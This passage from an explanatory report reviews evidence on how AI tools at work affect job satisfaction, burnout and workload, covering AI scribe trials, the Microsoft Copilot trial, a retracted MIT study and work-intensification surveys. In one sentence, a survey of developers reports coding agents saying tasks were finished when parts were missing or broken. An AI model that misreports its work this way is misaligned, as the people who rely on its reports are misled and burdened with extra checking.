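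Soffia and colleagues think insecurity explains much of the lower quality of life. In a second paper, on job quality, Soffia, Leiva-Granados and colleagues (2024) concluded that persistent insecurity cancels out many of the gains from new technologies unless employers deal with it. Workers in the focus groups described this fear. One sales representative saw the company replace a social media marketer with AI tools, which frightened colleagues at several levels. But the survey asked about technology, insecurity and health at the same time, so poor health may have made people more pessimistic about their jobs. Zhou and colleagues found that employee-centred personnel policies did not reliably offset the drawbacks of newer technologies, and that insecurity often rose even where such policies existed.

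### Does satisfaction rise with AI and then fall?

Some researchers argue that studies find small or conflicting effects because they test only for a steady rise or fall in satisfaction as AI use increases. They think a moderate amount of AI makes people more satisfied by removing boring tasks, but a large amount makes them less satisfied because they feel overloaded or replaceable.

Bryson and colleagues summarise three studies that found an upside-down U, with job satisfaction rising as AI adoption or exposure increases, then falling. Schulz and colleagues (2025) compared companies' adoption of AI with reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers. Companies that did a lot of research could adopt more AI before satisfaction fell. Chiong and Xie (2024) analysed millions of Glassdoor reviews from after ChatGPT's release and found the largest improvements in occupations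 with moderate exposure to AI, particularly in reviewers' views of their pay and tasks. Wu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a Chinese labour survey, with the largest fall among less-skilled workers. However, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a generally positive link between AI and satisfaction, also using Glassdoor reviews.

Glassdoor reviewers are not a representative sample of the workforce, because they choose whether to write a review and people with strong feelings are more likely to write one. The mix of reviewers can also change when a company adopts AI. If the company then lays people off, some of them will review it right away, and its rating may fall even if the remaining staff are as satisfied as before. This is a particular problem for Chiong and Xie's study, because American technology companies cut many jobs in the months around ChatGPT's release. Workers in the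 most exposed occupations may have been unhappy about the layoffs, whatever they thought of AI.

The Chinese survey avoids this problem because its sample was representative, but Wu and colleagues measured AI by region and had no data after 2018. People choose where to live, and the regions with the most AI may also have longer hours, higher rents and more ambitious workers. Any of these could reduce satisfaction at the top of the scale.

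Other Chinese studies add to the doubt. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Mental Health of Manufacturing Workers* used the 2018 wave of the same survey and linked AI to better mental health, with the largest benefit among low-skilled workers, the group that Wu and colleagues found most at risk. AI was associated with more overtime but also better working conditions. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformation to Industrial Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Mental Health*, used a different Chinese survey and also found better mental health in cities where industry had adopted more AI. Mental health and satisfaction can move in different directions, but for all of these results to be right, low-skilled workers would have to be both mentally healthier and less satisfied.

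There is also a statistical trap. Researchers usually look for an upside-down U by fitting a curve:

satisfaction = a + b × AI − c × AI²

The curve peaks where AI equals b / 2c. If AI runs from 0 to 10, b is 0.10 and c is 0.004, the peak is at 12.5, beyond the end of the scale. Satisfaction then rises more slowly at high levels of AI but never falls, even though c is positive. Researchers therefore need to show that satisfaction declines among the heaviest users, who tend to be the smallest group in their data.

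Of these, only the Finnish survey measured how much individuals relied on AI, and it shows no such decline. People for whom AI was totally essential scored 0.14 points higher on job satisfaction than non-users, and people for whom it was partly essential scored about the same as non-users. The first group had only 99 people, so the survey can't rule out an upside-down U, but its data show no sign of one.

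### What can these studies tell us about work in late 2026?

Far more people use AI at work now. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reported that 53% of American employees used it at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, based on a 2026 survey of employed American adults, found that about 52% used AI for at least one kind of task at work and 28% used it for four or more.

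In that survey, people who used AI for more tasks were slightly more satisfied with their lives. Each additional SD in the number of tasks went with 0.08 to 0.11 SD more life satisfaction, depending on which other characteristics the researchers accounted for. In Europe, however, *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* examined more than 8,000 employees in 27 countries and found that those more exposed to AI at work had slightly lower wellbeing. The American survey counted only tasks that people did with AI, while the European measure also included software that allocates work and tracks employees, which probably explains some of the difference. Both studies compare different people, so neither can show that AI made anyone more or less satisfied.

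The early spread of AI in Germany did not noticeably worsen the average mental health of experienced workers. Finnish employees who used AI in 2023 were not, on average, much less satisfied than similar colleagues. Anyone who claims that AI at work is bad for people in general has to explain why the harm didn't appear in these two older surveys, or argue that the newer tools are different.

The effects of AI on workers may well be different now. The German data end before generative AI was in common use, and the Finnish survey took place within about a year of ChatGPT's release. A translator who checked the odd phrase with software in 2020 might now spend the whole day correcting its drafts. The users have also changed. Many of the people who worked with AI in 2023 were probably enthusiasts who chose to use it, and someone whose manager insists on it may feel very differently.

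The same effect on users also changes the workforce average more when more people use AI. If the Finnish range for users, −0.04 to +0.17 SD, applied to a workforce in which 53% used AI, average satisfaction would change by between −0.02 and +0.09 SD. If only 9% used it, as in 2023, the change would be too small to notice.

Repeating the Finnish survey now would give a more precise answer. If half of a sample that size used AI, the smallest difference it could reliably detect would fall from 0.15 to about 0.09 SD. The survey would still compare users with non-users, so researchers would need to interview the same people repeatedly or run a randomised trial to separate the effect of AI from existing differences between the two groups.

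## What happens to hours, satisfaction and burnout when workers are given AI tools in a trial?

Since 2023, some employers have given AI tools to randomly chosen staff. Most of these trials measured only how much work people did, but a few also recorded burnout, feelings about the work or working hours. The clearest results come from medicine, where the tool takes over a task that most doctors would be glad to give up.

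### AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the note for the medical record, which the doctor then checks. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) cites a study in which doctors spent 49% of the office day on records and desk work and 27% with patients, then another hour or two on records in the evening. Like the invented claims software, a scribe does paperwork and leaves the decisions to the worker, so it should reduce burnout if any AI tool does.

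In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to a control group that worked as usual. The trial lasted two months. Its main outcome was time spent on notes, and the researchers measured exhaustion with questions from the Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index, scored from 0 to 4.

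Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, describe a trial of an AI scribe called Abridge at the University of Wisconsin. The researchers randomly assigned 66 clinicians, 48 of them doctors, to start using the scribe in one of three waves, so they could compare those who had it with those still waiting. They used the same Stanford index, scored from 1 to 5, but combined exhaustion with detachment from patients and colleagues into one burnout score.

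The table lists the effects, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where the researchers reported them. The Wisconsin burnout result comes from a review, *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*.

| Scribe | Time on notes | Exhaustion or burnout (both scales span 4 points) |
|---|---|---|
| DAX Copilot (UCLA) | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) |
| Nabla (UCLA) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |
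| Abridge (Wisconsin) | −20 minutes per 8-hour day (−26 to −15) | −0.44 (p < 0.001) |

A p-value below 0.001 means that the 95% confidence interval for the Wisconsin burnout effect can't be much wider than −0.70 to −0.18. Converting the effect into standard deviations (SD) requires the SD of scores at the start. Afshar and Baumann's slides give 0.96 for the whole group, but the SDs for the three waves were 0.80, 0.65 and 0.56, which together imply about 0.69, so the digits were probably swapped. With an SD of 0.69, burnout fell by about 0.64 SD, roughly ten times the estimated effect of 15 years of robot adoption on how meaningful Europeans found their work.

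The UCLA effects are smaller and less certain. Burnout was a secondary outcome, and Lukac and colleagues say larger trials at several centres need to confirm their findings on it. One reason for the difference may be that UCLA doctors used the scribes less, in about a third of visits, while the typical Wisconsin clinician used Abridge for 71% of notes.

The Wisconsin scribe had a much smaller effect on professional fulfilment, which includes finding the work satisfying and meaningful. Fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, or about 0.19 SD (p = 0.04). This was not statistically significant, because the researchers had split the usual 5% significance threshold between two main outcomes, so each needed a p-value below 0.025. The pattern is roughly what the job demands-resources model predicts, since a scribe removes a demand without giving the doctor more autonomy or support. But a trial of 66 people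 could easily miss a modest gain in fulfilment.

### Did doctors feel better because they saved time?

The evidence that saved time explains the fall in burnout is weak. At UCLA, the DAX group saved no measurable time on notes, but its exhaustion fell at least as much as the Nabla group's. The two groups also improved almost equally, by 2.8 and 2.7 points, on the Mini-Z, a questionnaire on burnout, stress and the working environment scored from 10 to 50.

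The time savings are also modest in ordinary use. epocrates' *AI scribe reduces charting burden, increases visits* (2026) describes a JAMA study of 8,581 clinicians at five centres. Those who adopted AI scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, but their time on records outside working hours did not change significantly. The study's senior author, quoted in RheumNow's *Modest Benefits with AI Scribes on EHR Documentation* (2026), doubts that the time saved can fully account for changes in burnout.

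Doctors may also overestimate how much time the tools save. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a 2026 pilot, system logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, but most of the doctors reported saving several hours a week. Burnout did not change significantly.

An AI scribe might help doctors even if it saves no measurable time. A doctor who no longer has to remember every detail until the note is written can listen properly, and checking a draft may feel easier than writing a note from scratch at 9pm. In interviews after the Wisconsin trial, ten clinicians described paying more attention to patients and feeling less mental strain.

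Expectations are another possible explanation, because doctors know whether they have a scribe. People who get a tool they wanted may rate their working lives more highly for a while, and people in the control group may be annoyed at missing out. Both reactions would make the scribe look better on a questionnaire without affecting the logs. A trial could test this by giving the control group some other welcome help, such as half an hour a day without appointments.

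I still expect some of the relief to be real, because the results for three products at two universities point the same way. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* (Sucharitrak, 2026) also cites a randomised crossover trial (Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) in which burnout and time on notes fell with both of the AI scribes tested. But if everyone in that trial had a scribe throughout, the randomisation only allows a comparison between the two scribes, and the fall itself is a before-and-after result.

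### Why do before-and-after studies look more dramatic?

Many of the best-known figures come from studies with no control group. In Olson, Meeker and colleagues' *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025), the share of outpatient clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an AI scribe. *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* (2025) covers Mass General Brigham and Emory Healthcare. The share with burnout there fell from 51% to 29%, according to UCSF DoC-IT, a research group at the University of California, San Francisco.

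Such studies are likely to exaggerate, for several reasons. People are most likely to volunteer for help when work is going badly, and some of them would have felt better a month later anyway. People who dislike the tool may stop using it or ignore the second survey. Olson and colleagues enrolled 451 clinicians but analysed only 263. If the other 188 started with the same rate of burnout and didn't improve, the fall across everyone who enrolled was about 7.6 percentage points, not 13.1. The health systems' own digital leaders recruited the participants, and several of the researchers disclosed ties to Abridge, as HealthDay's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribe linked to reduction in burnout* notes.

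The Wisconsin trial shows how much a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. The share of its clinicians with high fulfilment apparently rose by about 16 percentage points, from 25.8% to 41.5%, but the randomised estimate of 0.14 points would account for a rise of only about 6 percentage points.

But the contrast arises partly because the trials report changes in average scores, while the before-and-after studies report the share of people above a cut-off. When many people score close to the cut-off, a modest change in the average moves a lot of them across it. If exhaustion at UCLA was as spread out as burnout in Wisconsin, improvements of 0.23 and 0.32 points would reduce a burnout rate of 50% to about 37% and 32%, respectively. In Olson and colleagues' study, the average burnout score fell by only 0.47 on a ten-point scale, while the rate fell by 13 percentage points. The uncontrolled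 studies may therefore be describing an improvement of about the same size as the trials, though they are much weaker evidence that the scribe caused it.

Gong and colleagues pooled three studies and found that AI scribes reduced exhaustion by 0.35 points (0.12 to 0.58). They rated the certainty of the evidence that scribes reduce burnout as low, because there were few studies and the participants were early adopters who had volunteered. They also calculated that the effect in a new hospital might range from an improvement of 1.03 points to a worsening of 0.33, so a hospital manager can't assume that a scribe will help.

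### Office workers with Microsoft Copilot

Note-writing is unusually unpopular. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested a more general tool on a much larger and more varied group. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to a random half of 7,137 workers. Copilot can summarise email chains, draft replies and documents, and answer questions about meetings. The researchers tracked activity in Microsoft's email, meeting and word-processing software for six months.

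Before the trial, people spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot reduced this by an average of 1.3 hours across everyone who got the tool, including the 10% who never opened it. In the May 2025 version of the paper, the researchers also estimated a saving of 3.6 hours for people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. This estimate assumes that less frequent users saved nothing, so it is too high if they also saved time. In the November 2025 version, the researchers estimated a saving of about two hours a week among the 80% who used the tool, which is the better number to quote.

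Time spent on email outside regular hours also fell by an average of 0.3 hours (18 minutes) a week, from 2.2 hours. People replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they seem to have done the same work faster.

It's less clear what workers did with the time. Dillon and colleagues report that access to Copilot added 1.4 hours a week of "concentration time", which they define as any stretch of at least 30 minutes in the working day without email. This measure will tend to rise whenever people spend less time on email, whether they use the gap for careful thought, other chores or a break. The researchers found no significant change in time spent in meetings or in the number of documents people completed, and no sign that people took on different tasks.

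That stability may not last. The typical participant had just one close colleague with Copilot, so teams had little reason to reorganise their work around it. A firm that gives the tool to everyone might cut meetings, merge jobs or expect faster replies.

The trial also included no questions about how workers felt. Less email in the evening is probably good for people, but the study can't show that it made them more satisfied or less exhausted. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, whose marketing team recruited the firms. The National Bureau of Economic Research version of the paper says that the researchers had full discretion over the results.

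### Satisfaction in other workplaces

In a smaller trial, Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues studied 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm, some of whom got an AI assistant that could draw on the firm's own knowledge. HCL Review's *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026), a podcast summary, says the assistant increased satisfaction. But neither of the two abstracts that the business school INSEAD has published for the study mentions satisfaction, so the claim deserves little weight without a figure to support it.

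The abstracts do report something relevant to wellbeing. *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks* reports that after three months, employees with the assistant had more contact with colleagues and exchanged knowledge with them more often, contrary to the worry that people will ask a chatbot and stop talking to each other. The strength of this evidence depends on how the trial assigned the assistant, which the abstracts describe differently. This one says that the trial randomly assigned whole teams, while the revised one, *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, says that it randomly assigned members of the teams. If whole teams got the tool together, the trial compared 42 teams rather than 316 employees, and chance could more easily explain the result.

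In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on product ideas with or without AI, alone or in pairs. Those with AI reported more positive emotions, but they may have enjoyed using a new tool for one assignment without becoming more satisfied with their jobs.

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), a call-centre study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, includes a measure that doesn't rely on workers' own reports. A company gave its customer-support agents a tool that suggested replies during conversations, which they could use or ignore. It introduced the tool in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet. According to CFO Dive, a trade publication, an early version of the study found that agents with the tool solved 13.8% more problems an hour. Fewer of them left their jobs, particularly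 among newer staff, and customers were less likely to ask for a manager.

Fewer customers asked for a manager, and those who ask are often angry, so the agents probably had fewer hostile conversations. Brynjolfsson told Stanford's business school that the researchers don't know for sure why fewer agents left, but guessed that agents enjoy the job more when customers like them and they can solve problems faster. That seems reasonable, but new agents may also have stayed because they hit their targets sooner, which would make the job more secure or better paid without making it more interesting. The company also didn't choose at random who got the tool first, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

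### The disowned study of scientists

None of these tools took over the most interesting part of a skilled job. One widely discussed paper seemed to show what happens when AI does take over that part, but the paper is not reliable.

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described a randomised rollout of an AI tool to 1,018 scientists at a large American company that developed new materials. The tool supposedly generated ideas for materials, and the scientists judged which were worth testing. They reportedly discovered 44% more materials, but 82% became less satisfied with their work, mainly because they used their creativity and skills less.

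This was almost exactly what a deskilling theorist would predict, and it came with a large sample and random assignment. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised the paper, and The Wall Street Journal and Nature covered it. In the 6 May 2025 version of their paper, Dillon and colleagues listed it among the early studies of AI in real workplaces.

In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised doubts about Toner-Rodgers's paper with Acemoglu and Autor, who took the concerns to MIT. After an internal review, MIT announced on 16 May that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint site and from consideration at the Quarterly Journal of Economics, and said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university. It didn't publish the details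 of its review, citing student privacy. A revised version of Dillon and colleagues' paper, also from May 2025, no longer cites Toner-Rodgers's paper.

Articles still repeat the paper's claims without naming it. The figures of 82% of scientists losing satisfaction, 44% more materials discovered and AI automating 57% of "idea-generation" work all come from it. Readers can ignore any argument that depends on these figures.

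MIT's decision removes the most prominent trial evidence that AI tools reduce satisfaction, but it doesn't show that scientists enjoy using them. Researchers have to look elsewhere for evidence, for example to laboratory studies of motivation.

### What can't a short trial with volunteers detect?

Volunteers usually expect to like the tool. The Wisconsin trial accepted only clinicians who were willing to use a scribe, so its results don't show what would happen if a hospital made scribes compulsory. Participants could also generally ignore the tool when it didn't help. UCLA doctors didn't use it in about two-thirds of visits, and at one firm in the Copilot trial, people with access used it in only 6% of weeks. An employer who requires everyone to use a tool removes that choice and takes away some of the workers' autonomy.

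The other main limit of these trials is their length. The UCLA trial lasted two months, the Wisconsin trial 24 weeks and the Copilot trial six months. Afshar and Baumann found no sign that the benefit changed over time, which is evidence that initial enthusiasm doesn't fully explain it. But people can take years to lose a skill, and an employer may wait until a trial is over before changing workloads or cutting staff. Clinicians in the JAMA study already saw about one extra patient every two weeks after adopting a scribe. If managers fill all the saved time with appointments, the relief could disappear.

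Trials also tend to measure only the people who get the tool. Sucharitrak warns that some of the work that AI takes from doctors may end up with nurses and assistants, whose burnout few of these studies record. Other people may lose their work. After the Wisconsin trial, the health system expanded its use of AI scribes to 556 clinicians, and the number using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, saving $4.4 million. The trial's burnout scores don't include the human scribes.

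## Why does AI exhaust some workers and relieve others?

An AI scribe takes over one task that most doctors dislike. A general-purpose assistant can draft a contract, write code or summarise a meeting, so it can also change how much work people take on. Researchers use the term "work intensification" when people work faster, do more at once or take fewer pauses.

A tool can save time on every task and still exhaust the person using it. Suppose an analyst produces four reports a day, and each takes 90 minutes to write and 30 minutes to check. With AI, the writing takes 30 minutes, but the checking takes 45, because the analyst didn't write the draft and doesn't know where the mistakes might be. Each report now takes 75 minutes instead of two hours. If the analyst still produces four, the day is three hours shorter. If six becomes the norm, the day is only half an hour shorter, and the analyst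 spends four and a half hours of it checking instead of two.

The analyst's wellbeing therefore depends on who gets the saved time and how tiring the new work is. In the job demands-resources model, the two extra reports and the longer checks are both new demands.

### Eight months at a technology company

The closest look at this process is Ranganathan and Ye's *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026). From April to December 2025, they studied an American technology company with about 200 employees. They observed people at work two days a week, followed the company's internal communication channels and held more than 40 long interviews with staff in engineering, product, design, research and operations. The company paid for AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them.

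Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more of the day, often without being asked. Product managers and designers began to write code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. Many of them enjoyed this. But engineers then had to correct and finish their colleagues' AI-assisted code and coach them, often through chat messages or brief conversations at someone's desk. A survey of the designers alone might have found only benefits, because much of the extra work fell on the engineers.

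People also lost their breaks. They sent prompts at lunch, in meetings or while a file loaded, and some sent a prompt before leaving their desks so the AI could work while they were away. Typing a line to a chatbot hardly felt like work, but some people later realised their breaks no longer refreshed them.

The third change was more multitasking. An engineer might write code by hand while AI produced another version, or run several AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) at once. People also revived old projects because AI could work on them in the background. They felt productive, but they had to keep switching their attention and track more unfinished tasks. As colleagues saw how fast others worked, they came to expect that speed and relied on AI more to keep up. One engineer had hoped to work less but concluded, "You just work the same amount or even more."

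This is good evidence of how intensification can happen, but it comes from one firm of 200 people, with no comparison group. The firm might have become busier that year anyway because of a product launch or a hiring freeze. Ranganathan and Ye also didn't measure burnout. They warn that growing workloads can lead to it, but Rogelberg (2026) misreported this warning as a finding that AI had caused more burnout at the firm, in the Fortune article *‘AI brain fry’ is real*.

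Their title is also too general. In the randomised trial of Microsoft Copilot, workers spent less time on email in the evening and didn't appear to take on different tasks. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a two-year study in which developers with a code-completion tool did more core coding and less project management. A tool that helps people with their own jobs may be less likely to widen those jobs than one that lets a designer do an engineer's work.

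### When the employer expects more

At the technology company, people mostly added to their own workloads, but elsewhere managers have assigned the extra work. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of software professionals, one participant said "now my bosses think I can finish everything much faster" and reported that they were assigning more work to be done in less time. Another had taken over data science work after AI-related layoffs. Other participants said AI had made their work easier.

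*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of government employees in several countries, reports that about 80% of those who used generative AI thought it made them more productive, while about 30% said it had increased what others expected of them. The second figure could be higher in the private sector, where managers may have more reason to turn saved time into more output. In South Africa, more than 70% of users said AI had changed the scope of their daily work, compared with about 40% in the other regions. South African users were also generally the most positive about AI, so people don't necessarily resent such a change.

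### Is checking more tiring than doing the work?

Programmers have used AI agents more heavily than most workers, and many now spend much of their time supervising them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who work with coding agents. Most said agents reduced their workload (83%) and made coding more enjoyable (72%). But 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Common problems included agents that reported a task as finished when parts were missing or broken, and output that looked plausible but was wrong.

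Half of the developers, 101 people, reported both a lighter workload and demanding supervision. This is close to the 52% we would expect if the two answers were unrelated, since 83% reported a lighter workload and 63% reported demanding supervision. But about 60% of the roughly 168 developers who said agents reduced their workload found supervision this demanding, compared with about 77% of the other 35 or so. Demanding supervision may therefore cancel out the relief for some people, though the second group is small.

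In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), developers rated the mental load of individual development tasks at an average of 4.72 when they used AI and 4.14 when they didn't, a difference of 0.34 SD. They didn't feel significantly more productive on the tasks with AI. *Beyond Productivity* (2026) reports a gap in mental load of nearly one point across all kinds of tasks, even though the same developers tended to agree that AI reduces mental effort in general. The two papers may draw on the same field study, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

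Both answers could be right. A task might be more intense with AI but finish sooner, making the whole day easier. Developers may also turn to AI for hard tasks, which would have been tiring anyway. The comparison of 4.72 with 4.14 doesn't adjust for difficulty, so it can't show that AI made the work more demanding. *The Illusion of Relief* (Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 44 software practitioners in nine organisations, also found that effort had moved towards prompting, reviewing and correcting. It concludes that nobody can yet say whether total effort has gone up or down.

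Responsibility for the result seems to make checking harder. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), an interview study, one participant described reading AI output line by line because "I'm accountable for it". This may help explain why doctors and programmers have such different experiences. A doctor checking a scribe's note remembers the conversation, while a programmer checking an agent's code may have to work out what it does from scratch and will get the blame if it fails.

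Supervising machines can be interesting work. Armstrong and Shah (2026) point out in the MIT report *Humans in the Loop* that operators in nuclear power and aerospace have intense but interesting and well-paid jobs. People who watch over factory machines often earn less, and employers struggle to fill those jobs. Armstrong and Shah expect AI jobs to vary in a similar way. Reviewing hundreds of routine drafts would be tedious, while working out why a system has failed requires skill.

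### The "brain fry" survey

The best-known numbers on AI fatigue come from a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 1,488 American workers at large companies, reported in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026). According to Search Engine Journal, the survey took place in January 2026, and 41% of the respondents were leaders of some kind.

Among those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced "brain fry". According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, the question asked whether people had ever had "mental fatigue that results from excessive use of" AI tools, or from interacting with or overseeing them, beyond their cognitive capacity. This is a leading question because it describes the problem, names the cause and calls the use excessive, so the respondent only has to agree. It also asks whether this has *ever* happened, so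 one bad afternoon counts as much as daily exhaustion. Many people would probably also say yes if asked whether excessive meetings had ever tired them out. The 14% figure doesn't show whether AI is more tiring than the work it replaced.

Rogelberg reports that workers who had to oversee AI closely put 14% more mental effort into their jobs than those who didn't, and reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. But jobs that need close oversight of AI may be more demanding even without it. A lawyer, for example, has to check a contract more carefully than a marketer checks a slogan, whether or not AI drafted it.

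By contrast, people who used AI to take over repetitive tasks had 15% lower burnout scores. According to BCG's summary of the article, this use can spare people emotional exhaustion and leave more time for creative work. The survey links AI to both more fatigue and less burnout, depending on how people use it.

These results are compatible because the survey treated fatigue and burnout as different things. Burnout is chronic, but one of the researchers, Gabriella Rosen Kellerman, says of brain fry in Isarta's *"Brain Fry"*, a trade article, "When they take a break, it goes away." That recovery depends on people taking breaks, and at the company that Ranganathan and Ye studied, breaks were among the first things that AI use reduced. If that is common, short-term fatigue might build up into burnout, but a single survey can't show whether it does.

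News coverage exaggerated some of the other results. Rogelberg wrote that productivity "plummeted" among people who used four or more AI tools, but they still rated themselves as more productive than people who used one. Isarta reports average self-ratings, on a five-point scale, of 3.3 with one tool, 3.8 with two, 4.1 with three and 3.7 with four or more. Rogelberg also reports that 34% of workers with brain fry intended to quit, compared with 25% of other workers, but people who already want to leave may be more likely to say that their tools exhaust them.

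BCG also has a commercial interest in concluding that AI is worth having but that companies need to redesign work around it, because the firm advises companies on how to adopt AI. This doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the study, using a question about tiredness that doesn't mention AI.

A larger BCG survey from 2026 covered 11,749 white-collar employees in 14 countries. In *AI reshapes jobs while increasing mental demands*, Malinga (2026) reports that 67% of regular AI users said they were more satisfied with their jobs and 41% said the mental load was higher. These percentages add up to 108%, so if they describe the same group, at least 8% of users reported both more satisfaction and a higher mental load.

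### Does a clear strategy protect people from burnout?

The most detailed evidence on employers comes from *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), which uses a Gallup panel that surveyed more than 30,000 American employees between 2023 and early 2026, many of them more than once. The paper compares "frequent" users, who worked with AI at least a few times a week, with people who used it once a year or less. Employees reported how often they felt burned out at work, from never to always, and whether their organisation had communicated a clear plan or strategy for using AI.

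His model includes an interaction term, which measures how much the link between AI use and burnout changes when a workplace has a clear strategy. Adding this term to the effect of frequent use gives the gap in burnout between frequent users and non-users in workplaces with a clear strategy. The table shows this calculation for each of his comparisons, in SDs of burnout.

| Comparison | Frequent use, no clear strategy | Interaction | Frequent use, clear strategy |
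|---|---|---|---|
| Between different workers | +0.115 | −0.074 | +0.041 |
| Same worker over time | +0.047 | −0.048 | −0.001 |
| Same worker, allowing for trends in each occupation | +0.027 | −0.029 | −0.002 |
| Same worker around a change of employer | +0.272 | −0.234 | +0.038 |

Makridis writes in his abstract that a clear strategy "tends to flip both signs", meaning that frequent use goes with less burnout and more engagement, but the sums don't support this for burnout. With a clear strategy, the extra burnout that goes with frequent use shrinks from 0.115 SD to about 0.04 SD between different workers. It also shrinks to about 0.04 SD among people who changed employers, and to almost exactly zero in the other two comparisons. A rough margin of error for the first sum runs from −0.02 to +0.10 SD, so frequent use may add no burnout when the strategy is clear, but there is little sign that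 it reduces burnout.

Where there was a clear AI strategy, frequent AI users were 0.199 SD more engaged than non-users. Without one, they were 0.014 SD less engaged, which is practically no difference. When Makridis compared workers with themselves over time, the advantage under a clear strategy fell to about 0.075 SD.

The higher burnout among frequent AI users where there is no strategy is also less certain than the first row suggests. The difference falls by more than half when Makridis compares each person with themselves over time, which suggests that much of it reflects who uses AI. Frequent users include many senior leaders and well-paid professionals, whose jobs may be stressful with or without AI. Once he allows for trends in each occupation, the remaining 0.027 SD is not statistically significant.

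The results for people who changed employers look the most striking, and Makridis gives them particular weight because these workers moved between organisations. But the panel doesn't record who employs people, so he inferred a change when someone's reported tenure dropped by more than one year. This left about 3,500 observations for the burnout analysis. The penalty of 0.272 SD is statistically significant, but the interaction isn't, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.53 to +0.06. A new job also changes much more than the AI strategy. Someone who joins an understaffed team might burn out and use AI heavily to keep up, so the workload could cause both.

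### Is a clear strategy just good management?

An employer with a clear plan for AI may also have better managers, fairer workloads and more competent leaders. The survey recorded only what each employee perceived, so two people at the same company could give different answers. An exhausted employee, for example, might have ignored the announcement of the plan.

Makridis found that workers who received useful feedback and trusted their leaders were more likely to say their company had a clear strategy. He suggests that workers infer a strategy from how their managers behave. But feedback, trust, four other management ratings and the workers' characteristics together explained only 5% of the variation in who reported a clear strategy, so most of it must come from something else, such as whether the company actually had a plan.

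Even so, trust could explain a lot of the lower burnout. The estimates below combine Makridis's comparisons between workers, and are in standard deviations relative to people who don't use AI and whose employer has no clear strategy.

| Worker | Burnout | Engagement | Job satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely or never uses AI, clear strategy | −0.094 | +0.173 | +0.182 |
| Uses AI frequently, no clear strategy | +0.115 | −0.014 | −0.054 |
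| Uses AI frequently, clear strategy | −0.053 | +0.372 | +0.272 |

People who hardly use AI are also less burned out when their employer has a clear AI strategy. An AI plan shouldn't make much difference to them, so a clear strategy looks like a sign of better management in general. Greater trust in leaders could account for the whole 0.094 difference in burnout. If about 23% of workers report a clear strategy, as in the job-changer sample, Makridis's results imply that those workers trust their leaders about 0.24 SD more than others do. Each SD of trust goes with 0.41 SD less burnout, and multiplying the two gives 0.10 SD.

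Trust doesn't explain the extra difference among frequent users as easily. It was associated with lower burnout whether or not people used AI, and the link was no stronger among frequent users in the main comparison. A clear strategy may therefore help frequent users in particular, for example by making clear which tasks to use AI for and how much checking is enough. But the extra difference (an interaction of −0.074 SD) is only borderline significant.

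The engagement result has a different weakness. Makridis used four Gallup items, which cover whether people know what is expected of them, can do what they do best, have someone who encourages their development, and feel that their opinions count. Gallup's measure doesn't cover energy, enthusiasm or absorption. A manager who explains the AI strategy well probably does well on several of the four items anyway, so part of the link is built into the questions. Makridis is also affiliated with Gallup, which sells surveys and advice on managing people.

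### What could employers do about it?

One proposal is to let workers choose which tasks to hand over to AI. Armstrong and Shah recommend starting with work that both staff and employers would be glad to lose, and report that some companies met resistance when they used AI for tasks people enjoyed. Their MIT group's summary describes a study of more than 50 companies, but some of these organisations only attended meetings. The researchers interviewed people at just over 20, often managers rather than the staff who used the tools. Google helped fund the work. Real cases informed their advice, but they didn't test whether companies that followed it had less burnout.

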